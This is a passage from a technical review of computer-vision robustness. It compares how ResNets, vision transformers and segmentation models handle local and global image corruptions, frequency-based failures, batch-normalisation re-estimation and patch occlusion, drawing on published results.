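| VMamba-B | State space model, which scans the patches in sequence | 87% | 55% |
| Swin-B | Transformer with attention inside small windows | Over 90% | 80% |

ResNet-50's weakness doesn't extend to all convolutional networks, because ConvNeXt-B kept half its accuracy with nearly five times as many 16-pixel blocks missing as ResNet-50 did. The models differ in training and size as well as design, so the table can't show which of these caused the gap. The images were also easier than average, since ResNet-50 got 96.7% of them right when clean, far above its usual accuracy on the full validation set.

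Every model in the table did worse with the smaller blocks at the same coverage. For ViT-B, which divides the image into 16-pixel patches, much of this is because smaller blocks damage more patches. Removing 10% of the 16-pixel blocks damages 10% of the patches, but removing 10% of the 8-pixel blocks damages 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), because each patch contains four of them. ViT-B's accuracy with 10% of the 8-pixel blocks removed was 94.2%, between its results with 30% and 40% of whole patches missing (95.1% and 92.8%). At higher coverage it did better than this calculation predicts, probably because a partly damaged patch still carries some information.

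ResNet-50's accuracy may depend more on the length of the border between black and clean areas than on coverage. Swingler's 90 small boxes covered 3% of the image and had about 1,300 pixels of border. At the half-accuracy points in Malik and colleagues' test, the border was about 2,100 pixels long for 8-pixel blocks and 1,800 for 16-pixel blocks, allowing for blocks that touch. Across these three cases, coverage varies almost sixfold, but border length varies only about 1.6-fold. The studies used different images and possibly different network weights, so this pattern needs a direct test.

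Shuffling whole patches is the closest newer counterpart to swapping pixels. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks when patches were shuffled. Shuffling disrupts the layout of the picture but preserves the detail inside each patch, so it doesn't test the local damage that made Swingler's random swaps so effective.

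Other recent results don't show local corruptions to be generally worse. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their corruption levels by PSNR and SSIM. At the first two levels, the classifier mentioned above had 60% and 48% accuracy with pixel dropout, a local corruption, and 59% and 50% with Gaussian noise. In *CLEAR* (2026), the multimodal model Bagel answered questions about corrupted images. At the hardest setting, its average score over six sets of questions was 58.9% with a dirty lens and 58.7% with exchanged blocks, which both seem local from their names, compared with 57.8% with lens blur and 59.8% with Gaussian noise. Similar scores can't rule out an effect of extent unless the corruptions are also equally strong.

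### One corruption in all four combinations

A tester can separate the two distinctions by using the same underlying corruption in every combination. Gaussian noise works well:

| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One saved noise pattern on every image | A new noise pattern for each image |
| Local | One saved pattern inside one saved mask | A new pattern inside a new mask for each image |

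Each mask should cover the same share of the image, for example a quarter. The local noise should be tested at two strengths. The first uses the same standard deviation as the global noise, which shows how much harm remains when most of the image is clean. The second doubles the standard deviation, which for a quarter-image mask matches the squared error of the global noise before clipping.

The same runs can fill both the fixed and random columns. The tester can make ten noise patterns, each with its own mask, and run every image with every pattern. The results for one pattern across all the images show the effect of a fixed corruption. Picking one of the ten patterns at random for each image gives a random corruption. With 590 images, one global version and two local ones, this takes 17,700 classifications per level.

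Accuracy averaged over all ten patterns is the same in both columns because both averages use the same results. Randomness alone therefore can't lower a model's expected accuracy. Accuracy could differ if the model had adapted to one fixed pattern, as Nguyen and colleagues' transformer did to its fixed rearrangement.

Accuracy can still vary more in one column than in another, because a single saved mask can make the whole test easier or harder. If the images' chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all patterns were equally hard, the ten accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. A much larger standard deviation would mean that the choice of pattern or position affects accuracy.

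The effect of extent is the difference between the local and global rows, calculated for each image. Repeating the test with motion blur would show whether that effect depends on the mechanism. The blur length would stay constant, while its direction would be either the same for every image or chosen anew for each one. If, at the same squared error, local damage is worse than global damage for noise but milder for motion blur, then neither is worse in general.

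## Failures that whole-image corruptions reveal

Fog and Gaussian noise are both global corruptions, but training a network on noisy images can raise its accuracy on noise and lower it on fog. Much of this happens because a corruption may disturb detail at a scale the model relies on, or may push the model's internal features outside the range of values they had in training.

### Coarse and fine detail

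Spatial frequency is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance in an image. A sky that darkens gradually towards the top has low frequencies, while grass, fur and sharp edges have high ones. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies and directions, and adding the waves together restores the image. In photographs, most of the energy (the squared strength of the waves) is at low frequencies.

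Global corruptions affect these waves in different ways. Gaussian noise adds equal energy at every frequency on average, so it hides fine detail first. Blur removes mainly fine detail. For example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels keeps 93% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, but less than 1% for one that repeats every 4. Fog adds smooth, mostly low-frequency clouds. Lower contrast shrinks every wave by the same factor, so most of the energy it removes is also at low frequencies.

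Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that a network can classify images from coarse colour or fine detail alone. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour, and about 50% on pictures reduced to fine detail that people can barely see. Ordinary training therefore does nothing to stop a network from relying on fine detail, even though noise easily destroys it.

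To find the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images:

x′ = x + r · v · U

Here U is a wave with an L2 norm of 1, v is the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The error rate for each wave becomes one point on a sensitivity map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. The ImageNet tests used v = 15.7, which raises and lowers pixel values by up to about 25 out of 255 on a 224 × 224 image.

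The ordinary ResNet-50 made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves cut its accuracy to below 30%. At v = 24, or about 39 grey levels, some waves cut its accuracy to below 10%, though the picture was still recognisable.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) tested small vision transformers on ImageNet-C̄, a set of corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. At the highest severity, sine-wave patterns cut accuracy to 31% for DeiT-S and 25% for ViT-S. With brownish noise, which is mostly low-frequency, their accuracy was 66% and 60%. The models also discarded redundant patches to save computation, but this lowered DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet-C by only one or two percentage points. The sine-wave patterns and brownish noise may differ in strength, so frequency might not explain the whole gap.

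A wave with a single frequency fills the entire image, so a sensitivity map tests only global corruptions.

### Why training on noise can hurt on fog

Yin and colleagues made the same map for a ResNet-50 that they had trained with Gaussian noise. It was less sensitive to high frequencies than the ordinary network but more sensitive to the lowest ones. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five levels, changed accordingly:

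| Corruption | Kind | Ordinary training | Noise training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | Local | 42.1% | 67.9% | +25.8 |
| Gaussian noise | Global | 44.9% | 69.6% | +24.6 |
| Glass blur | Global | 41.9% | 52.2% | +10.3 |
| Defocus blur | Global | 50.2% | 52.9% | +2.7 |
| Zoom blur | Global | 36.6% | 36.5% | −0.1 |
| Brightness | Global | 69.8% | 66.9% | −2.9 |
| Contrast | Global | 44.5% | 35.8% | −8.7 |
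| Fog | Global | 57.2% | 47.4% | −9.8 |

Global corruptions don't form one group, since noise training improved accuracy on Gaussian noise but reduced it on fog. Its effect on impulse noise, a local corruption, was almost the same as on Gaussian noise. Average accuracy over the 12 corruptions tested rose from 51% to 57%, even though accuracy fell on fog and contrast.

Training on noise could change a network in many ways, so Yin and colleagues also manipulated frequency directly by training networks with a filter applied to the input. A filter that removed high frequencies raised accuracy from 42% to 60% on glass blur but lowered it from 57% to 40% on fog. A filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog but lowered it from 45% to 40% on Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies improved results on both fog and contrast, although the researchers write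 that it made results worse on every corruption, as it did on CIFAR-10.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues shows the limits of the frequency explanation. They generated random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because so much of the content of photographs is at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that fog, unlike added noise, also fades the picture underneath.

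Lowering contrast doesn't fit the frequency explanation perfectly either, because it weakens fine and coarse detail in equal proportion. A network that has learned to treat faint variations as noise may miss the faint edges in a low-contrast image.

### Checking for reliance on certain frequencies

A tester can compute the share of each corruption's energy that is at high frequencies:

h = ‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

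Here c(x) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Yin and colleagues' filter for 32 × 32 images keeps a 27 × 27 block of frequencies, so Gaussian noise has an h of about 0.71 before clipping. Uniform brightening has an h of 0. The tester then plots two models' difference in accuracy against h, with one point per corruption. If the difference grows with h, the models probably differ in how much they rely on high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when comparing the noise-trained network with the ordinary one.

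The full ImageNet sensitivity map takes about 99 million classifications, because it tests 1,985 different waves on all 50,000 validation images. The waves come from a 63 × 63 block of frequencies, after removing duplicates. Testing a dozen waves of equal norm on 1,000 images would give a rough map with 12,000 classifications.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, offer a method that takes less computation. They calculate how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then take the Fourier transform of those responses. This needs only one gradient calculation per image, but it measures the response only to tiny changes, so a tester should confirm the result with a few stronger waves.

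### Shifted feature statistics

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at every position. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, then apply batch normalisation, which puts each channel on a standard scale:

ẑ = (z − μ) / σ

The network then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions in a batch of images. After training, the network normally uses fixed averages of these values from training, so that its output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

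The averages that batch normalisation stores during training can be wrong for corrupted images. Suppose a channel had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and noise changes these to 2 and 3. Normalising with the stored values leaves the channel unchanged, so the next layer receives inputs on a scale that did not occur in training. Normalising with the mean and standard deviation measured on noisy images brings the channel back to 0 and 1.

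Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tried this on ImageNet-C without labels or retraining. ResNet-50's accuracy improved in all four groups:

| ImageNet-C group | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 26.7% | 41.6% | 14.9 |
| Digital | 45.6% | 58.5% | 12.8 |
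| Weather | 46.1% | 56.2% | 10.0 |
| Blur | 35.1% | 44.3% | 9.2 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 50.7% | 11.5 |

Papers often report such results as the mean corruption error, or mCE, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. It is the average of 15 ratios, each dividing a model's errors on one corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. Re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2.

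ResNet-50 has about 76% accuracy on clean images and lost 37 points on corrupted ones. Re-estimating the mean and variance recovered only 11.5 of those points, although Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifts in mean and variance can explain most of the damage from corruptions. The remaining loss must have other causes, such as missing detail. For Gaussian blur, one of the extra corruptions, re-estimation lowered the error rate only from 58.1% to 57.4%.

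Re-estimating batch normalization statistics can also lower accuracy. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-estimated these statistics for a small CIFAR-10 network from 32 images. At severity level 3, the network's accuracy rose from 33% to 62% on Gaussian noise but fell from 90% to 83% on brightness and from 76% to 69% on JPEG compression. The network already handled brightness almost as well as one trained on it, so it had little to gain, and estimates from 32 images are imprecise. On ImageNet-C, correcting only the mean or only the variance left ResNet-50 less accurate than correcting neither.

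When few images are available, Schneider and colleagues mix the old and new statistics:

μ̄ = (N · μ_train + n · μ_test) / (N + n)

They do the same for the variance. Here n is the number of test images and N sets how much weight the training statistics get. With N = 16, even one image lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Without the training statistics, it took about eight images to beat the original network, and the benefit levelled off after 16 to 32 images.

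To check for this kind of failure, a tester can set only the batch normalisation layers to training mode and run the corrupted images again. A large gain means that shifted statistics caused many of the errors. The images should be in random order, because a batch of nothing but dogs would give the statistics of dogs. A tester can also measure each channel's shift directly:

d² = ((μ_test − μ_train) / σ_train)² + (1 − σ_test / σ_train)²

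In the example above, d² is 4 + 4 = 8. Schneider and colleagues averaged this kind of distance over the network's layers and used it to predict ResNet-50's error rate. For each ImageNet-C group, they fitted a line to the one extra corruption and applied it to the group's other corruptions. The predictions were off by an average of 6 to 7 points for noise and digital corruptions, and 11 for blur and weather.

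Re-estimation works on random corruptions as well as fixed ones, because averaging over many images evens out the individual draws. But it does little for a mixture of corruption types. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and levels together, re-estimation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

*Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) describes a test in which the corruption changed after a set number of 16-image batches. For ResNet-18, continuous updating beat the paper's own method only when the corruption stayed the same for 32 batches (512 images). Some newer studies test both constant and changing corruptions. For example, *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) includes one test that resets the model before each new corruption and another that mixes all 15 corruptions.

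### Re-estimation when only part of the image is corrupted

Batch normalisation uses one mean and one standard deviation for all positions in a channel. If a share r of the positions is corrupted, re-estimation gives

mean = (1 − r)μ₀ + rμ₁

variance = (1 − r)σ₀² + rσ₁² + r(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

where the subscript 0 marks clean positions and 1 marks corrupted ones. These values suit neither region. Suppose both regions have a standard deviation of 1, and corruption raises the mean from 0 to 2 over a quarter of the positions. The new mean is 0.5 and the new standard deviation is 1.32. After normalisation, the corrupted region's mean is 1.13 instead of 2, but the clean region's is −0.38 instead of 0. If the corruption covered everything, re-estimation would remove the shift completely.

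The share r is measured over positions in the feature map, so it can differ greatly from coverage. Each filter in ResNet-50's first layer takes in 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values. Impulse noise at ImageNet-C's lowest level corrupts 3% of the values in an image, so only about 1% of the filter positions (0.97¹⁴⁷) have no corrupted input. Scattered local noise therefore acts like a global corruption from the first layer on. By contrast, a single 112 × 112 square covers a quarter of a 224 × 224 image and affects only about 28% of the filter positions.

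Re-estimation should therefore help with scattered damage and do less for one compact patch. Schneider and colleagues' results for spatter, a local corruption, fit the first half of this prediction. Re-estimation lowered the error rate on spatter from 50.8% to 41.6%, nearly as large an improvement as on the four global weather corruptions, where the rate fell from 53.9% to 43.8%. But splashes can land all over the image, so spatter doesn't test the case of a single patch. Results for Gaussian blur, which is global, barely improved, so how much of the image a corruption covers doesn't by itself determine whether re-estimation works.

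A more direct test would compare the same Gaussian noise applied to the whole image, to scattered pixels, and to one square. With saved masks, the tester could also calculate separate statistics for the clean and corrupted regions. If separate statistics restored much more accuracy than shared ones, mixing the two regions would be the cause.

### Models without stored statistics

Vision transformers and ConvNeXt normally use layer normalisation, which calculates its mean and variance from the current image. These models have no stored averages to replace, but corruption can still shift their features. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the features of different images become more alike, both within and between classes, as corruption gets stronger.

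*NEO* (2025) presents a correction that re-centres the internal features of vision transformers. It raised a small transformer's accuracy from 16.0% to 19.7% on contrast and from 22.9% to 26.0% on glass blur. A large transformer improved from 39.7% to 42.9% on contrast and from 44.8% to 46.4% on glass blur. These gains are much smaller than those of ResNet-50 from re-estimation, although the methods and test conditions differ.

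Extensive training data can also remove the benefit of re-estimation. Schneider and colleagues tested networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. These networks do use batch normalisation, but re-estimation lowered the mCE of one only from 51.7 to 51.6 and raised that of a larger one from 45.7 to 47.3.

### Global changes that leave shapes intact

Some global corruptions, such as the fade to grey in Swingler's test, change every pixel but do little harm. Removing colour preserves most edges, because neighbouring objects usually differ in brightness as well as colour. Uniform brightening adds the same amount to each pixel, so the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same until some pixels reach their maximum value. Until then, a filter that responds only to these differences gives the same output.

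*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation:

| Corruption | AlexNet | ResNet-50 trained with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 44.3% | 60.1% |
| Brightness | 40.6% | 58.9% |
| Contrast | 8.4% | 52.4% |
| Motion blur | 13.0% | 39.2% |

Both models did best on changes to saturation and brightness, which preserve outlines. Lowering contrast also preserves them, but AlexNet nearly always failed on it, so intact edges are not enough if they become too faint for the network. The ResNet-50 probably benefited from training with DINO, a method that uses no labels and randomly alters the colour and contrast of training images.

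Fading to black shows how a network can fail even when the shapes survive. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor k turns each first-layer feature z into kz + b, where b is the same for every image, apart from effects at the borders. The re-estimated mean is kμ + b and the standard deviation is kσ, so normalisation gives

(kz + b − kμ − b) / (kσ) = (z − μ) / σ

In a ResNet, batch normalisation comes straight after the first filters. If its statistics are computed from the faded images, its output is the same as for the original picture, apart from rounding. Fading to black therefore does harm only through shifted statistics and rounding. Swingler's ResNet50 fell to half accuracy at about an eighth of the original brightness, where about 30 grey levels remain. Re-estimating the statistics should restore most of the lost accuracy, and a tester could easily check this.

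### Robust features and depth

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces where in a network corruption affects individual features. It calls a feature robust if corrupting the image changes the feature by less than a set amount, relative to the change in the image. A robust pathway is the chain of calculations that produces such a feature. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from early to deeper layers under both Gaussian noise and fog.

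The researchers then tested whether stable pathways matter for accuracy. They ranked the pathways in the first layer by stability, switched off one half at a time, and trained a new final classifier on clean images. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when it kept the more stable half. However, a feature that never responds would count as perfectly stable. A network with less informative features could also lose less accuracy because its clean accuracy is lower to begin with, so a fair comparison also needs its accuracy on corrupted images.

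Yang and colleagues' training method keeps the most stable pathways and replaces the others with altered copies of them, for example with the filters flipped. It lowered the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

Cha and colleagues found a related effect in DeiT-S. They randomly changed the features of each patch by 10% at one layer and measured the effect on the network's final summary of the image. Changes in early layers had larger effects than changes in later ones. The network damped these early changes, but less effectively when the image was already corrupted. An early change altered the summary by about 6% on clean images and by 7% to 9% on images with the strongest corruptions.

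### ImageNet-C in 2025 and 2026

ResNet-50's results from 2019 and 2020 are now mainly a baseline. *DINOv3* (2025) compares much larger models by training a simple classifier on clean ImageNet photographs while leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
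| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

Neither clean accuracy nor size explains this order. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its score is ten points worse. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have about 7 billion parameters, and EVA-CLIP has 18 billion. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues likewise found in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) that robustness doesn't necessarily grow with model or data size.

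Among smaller models, Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with modern training and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base. Their method lowers these scores to 61.5 and 50.7. Published ImageNet-C scores can be mCE or plain error rates, so a tester should check the formula before comparing results from different papers.

Overall scores don't show which corruptions remain hardest. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) gives results by type and level for a DeiT-S trained on 100 ImageNet classes. These are its accuracies on eight of the corruptions:

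| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Zoom blur | 63.0% | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| Motion blur | 70.3% | 53.2% | 37.3% |
| Defocus blur | 63.5% | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| Contrast | 72.3% | 62.7% | 19.5% |
| Shot noise | 74.2% | 55.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 57.2% | 16.1% |
| Impulse noise | 71.8% | 55.8% | 15.8% |

At level 5, the three noises and contrast are the hardest. At level 1, zoom and defocus blur are harder than any of them.

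The same paper's new model, which processes only selected patches, did better than DeiT-S on noise at level 5 but worse on contrast and defocus blur. Its accuracy was 18.2% on Gaussian noise, compared with 16.1% for DeiT-S, and 14.6% on contrast, compared with 19.5% for DeiT-S. This resembles the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found, although the cause may be different.

Noise is also difficult for models with much broader training. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise clearly lowers CLIP's accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. Only these two corruptions had a consistent effect across versions of the model. *Technical note on* (2026), which studies adapting models without further training, reports that a small DINOv3 had 41.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with level-2 Gaussian noise, compared with 76.9% with reduced contrast. A ResNet-50 had about the same accuracy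 on the noisy images, at 42.2%.

Glass blur still affects large models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that the blur lowered a large CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%.

Contrast is the easiest of these corruptions to underestimate. At level 3, DeiT-S handled it better than every other corruption except brightness, but then lost 43 points over the next two levels.

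## Failures that partial corruptions reveal

A corruption that covers only part of an image leaves a clean area for comparison, so a tester can distinguish failures that a whole-image corruption mixes together. The damage may hide evidence the model needs, such as a dog's head, and it may also cause errors in areas it never touched. The same patch may do more harm in the centre of the image than in a corner, even if it hides nothing important in either place.

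### How local damage travels through a network

In a convolutional network, damage spreads outwards layer by layer. A 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its immediate neighbours, so one wrong pixel can alter a 3 × 3 square after the first layer, a 5 × 5 square after the second and a 21 × 21 square after the tenth. The damage spreads faster once the network has shrunk its feature maps. If the maps are an eighth of their original width, each further layer of 3 × 3 filters widens the affected area by 16 pixels of the original image. The filters apply the same weights to every region, so they can't give a damaged region less weight than a clean one.

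A ResNet ends by averaging its features over all positions and calculating the label scores from that average. The score calculation is linear, so each label's score is the average of the scores each position would give on its own. Suppose every clean position gives "dog" 4 points and "maze" none, while every damaged position gives "maze" 10 points and "dog" none. "Maze" wins once more than about 29% (4/14) of the positions are damaged. If the damaged positions gave no points to either label, "dog" would still win with only one clean position left. Damage that creates misleading features can therefore do far more harm than damage that only removes useful ones.

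A vision transformer can adjust how much each patch counts. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write the new features of patch i as a weighted sum over all patches j:

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ)

In a vision transformer, an attention layer updates each image patch with a weighted average of the features of all patches, where the weights are a softmax of relevance scores. Damage to some patches can therefore reach every patch in a single layer, but its influence depends on these scores. If all scores start equal and corruption lowers the scores of half the patches by 2, those patches get only 12% of the total weight. If it raises their scores by 2, they get 88%.

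Gu and colleagues produced attention maps that fit this account. When they corrupted patches on the main object, the transformer DeiT gave those patches less weight. A ResNet's feature map looked almost the same as it did for the clean image, which suggests that the network treated the damaged patches as normal. This evidence is limited because the maps cover only a few example images and the researchers used a different visualisation method for each architecture.

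### Accuracy inside and outside the damaged area

When a classifier gets a partly corrupted image wrong, its single label doesn't show whether the damage hid the object or disturbed the features of the clean area. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a tester can score the clean pixels separately. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use the corruption mask M to calculate two accuracies:

accuracy inside = correct pixels where M = 1 / all pixels where M = 1

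accuracy outside = correct pixels where M = 0 / all pixels where M = 0

Low accuracy inside the corrupted region means that the model couldn't recover the damaged content, either from what remained of it or from the surroundings. If accuracy falls outside the region, the corruption has also affected the model's predictions for undamaged parts of the image.

The researchers tested 14 segmentation models on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. (The first version of their paper, from April 2025, counted 15 models.) Their grid masks had patches of 256 × 256 pixels, each corrupted with a probability of one half. They ran every model five times with the same random seeds. The corruptions were brightness, snow and Gaussian noise, at ImageNet-C's levels 1, 3 and 5. These are the results for six of the models at level 5:

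| Model | Clean image | Noise: inside | Noise: outside | Snow: inside | Snow: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3% | 34.8% | 73.0% | 19.6% | 69.9% |
| BiSeNet-ResNet101 | 82.3% | 22.4% | 70.7% | 19.8% | 68.2% |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 76.7% | 20.2% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 59.9% |
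| PIDNet-S | 80.0% | 12.2% | 52.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% |

The two SegFormers are transformers, and the other models are mainly convolutional. Under noise, DeepLabV3-ResNet lost 22.5 points of accuracy on uncorrupted pixels, while SegFormer-B1 lost 3.2. Since the noise covered about half the image, roughly a quarter of DeepLabV3-ResNet's total loss came from uncorrupted pixels, compared with 8% of SegFormer-B1's. A single accuracy score for the whole image would have combined the losses on corrupted and uncorrupted pixels.

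The snow results show that limiting the spread of damage and recovering the damaged area are separate abilities. SegFormer-B1 did slightly worse than DeepLabV3-ResNet inside the snow-covered area but 8 points better outside it. Brightness did less damage. At level 5, SegFormer-B1 had 66.0% accuracy inside the corrupted area and 78.6% outside it, compared with 64.8% and 73.0% for DeepLabV3-ResNet.

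The models' ranking also depends on how much of the image is corrupted. When level-3 snow covered a small part of the image, both DeepLabV3 models did about as well as the SegFormers, inside and outside the snowy area. The DeepLabV3 models' errors rose faster as snow covered more of the image. With noise, the SegFormers did better even when only a small part was corrupted.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute the SegFormers' lead to attention, which can draw on clean areas anywhere in the image. But both transformers belong to one family, and the experiment didn't hold training or other design features constant. Under the strongest noise, the convolutional models' accuracy losses on clean pixels ranged from 12 points for BiSeNet-ResNet101 to 27 for PIDNet-S, so knowing that a model is convolutional isn't enough to predict how much accuracy it will lose there. The clean accuracy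 figures may also be hard to interpret, because the formulas count pixels but the heading, "MAcc", usually means an average over classes, in which a thin pole would count as much as the road.

The experiment doesn't show how far a corruption's effects extend, because about 94% of the clean patches away from the image's border had at least one corrupted neighbour (1 − 0.5⁴). A tester can measure this by corrupting one region and comparing error rates among clean pixels at different distances from its edge. If errors are concentrated near the edge, ordinary filters are probably spreading the effects. If they occur at every distance, the cause is more likely an operation that combines features from the whole image. Some convolutional models also have such operations.

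Object detectors also give answers at many places in an image, but their usual score combines these answers into one number. If errors stayed inside the damaged area and objects were evenly spread, corrupting a quarter of the image would cause about a quarter of the loss from corrupting all of it. Wu tested a detector that finds vehicles in paired colour and infrared pictures taken from drones. The baseline version kept 96.2% of its clean score with noise on 25% of the colour image, 93.8% with noise on 50%, and 88.5% with noise everywhere. With parts of the infrared image missing, it kept 94.0% at 25% coverage, 87.5% at 50%, and 78.8% when the whole infrared image was missing. Corrupting a quarter of the image caused 33% of the full loss for noise and 28% for missing infrared, compared with about two-fifths for the central blur in the same study. The excess over a quarter is consistent with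 errors spreading beyond the damaged area, but artificial edges or more vehicles in the chosen area could also explain it.

### The order reverses under adversarial patches

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested models with patches computed to cause errors in the rest of the image. The models that were most robust to ordinary local corruption did worst against these patches. In one result, a small patch in the centre lowered a transformer's accuracy on the untouched area from 73% to 25%. DeepLabV3-ResNet was much more robust. PSPNet, a convolutional model that also draws on features from large regions, lost a lot of accuracy when the patch was bigger.

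Gu and colleagues found the same reversal in classifiers and gathered evidence that attention causes it. Transformers became more robust to adversarial patches when the researchers evened out the attention weights, so that no single patch could dominate. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches but has no attention, was about as robust as a ResNet. So was Swin, which limits attention to small windows.

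*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, however, reports that transformers withstood adversarial patches better than a ResNet. The results probably disagree because the tests differed in strength. That study used a patch designed to work on many images, whereas Gu and colleagues computed one for each image and considered general-purpose patches too weak for their comparison. Under either test, a good score on ordinary local corruption can't replace testing with adversarial patches.

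Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also tried averaging the outputs of two models:

g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

Here f₁ is a convolutional model and f₂ a SegFormer. With γ = 0.4, the combination kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to adversarial patches and considerably reduced errors under local noise, without lowering accuracy on clean images. The code is worth checking before anyone repeats this, because the formula and the description of the results are inconsistent. In the formula, a higher γ gives more weight to the convolutional model, but the results are described as if a higher γ favoured robustness to noise, which is SegFormer's strength.

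### Hidden and corrupted patches in classification

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* tested how missing information affects accuracy by blacking out some of the 196 patches in each ImageNet validation image. With a random half of the patches hidden, DeiT-S was still 70% accurate. ResNet50, which has about the same number of parameters, was 0.1% accurate, which is chance level for a thousand labels. The larger DeiT-B was still 37% accurate with 90% of the image hidden. These figures are averages over five random draws.

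Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation for ResNet50's collapse. The researchers also compared each network's final features for the clean and damaged images, using a correlation that equals 1 if the features don't change:

| Share of patches hidden | ResNet50 | DeiT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

ResNet50's features were very different from the original ones even with three-quarters of the picture still visible. The black squares must have disturbed the features as well as hiding content, as in the example where damaged positions push the prediction toward "maze".

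The study also hid patches according to their importance, which it estimated from the attention of a transformer trained with DINO. The percentages are shares of this attention, not of the area, and a tenth of the pixels can receive half of the attention. Hiding the most important half may therefore black out far less of the picture than hiding the least important half. DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7% on clean images, 75.5% with a random half of the area hidden, and 68.1% and 71.3% in the two versions guided by DINO. The caption mixes up the terms for object and background, so it is unclear which of the last two figures belongs to which version.

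The researchers shifted the masks out of line with the transformers' patches to check whether the alignment had favoured those models. The transformers stayed ahead of ResNet50, but ViT-L, the largest of them, lost much of its accuracy. The researchers also blacked out single pixels instead of patches, which generally did more harm at 50% coverage. This fits the later finding that smaller blocks lower accuracy more.

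Not all convolutional networks share ResNet50's weakness, as ConvNeXt-B's results showed. RegNetY, another convolutional family, also did better than ResNet50, though worse than the small transformer DeiT-T.

Gu and colleagues removed one alternative explanation by training ResNets with exactly the same settings as DeiT models of similar size. They took 10,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly and applied each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, at the highest level, to randomly chosen patches. The table lists the share of images that each model then got wrong, averaged over the corruptions:

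| Patches corrupted | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (16%) | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 (49%) | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 (82%) | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
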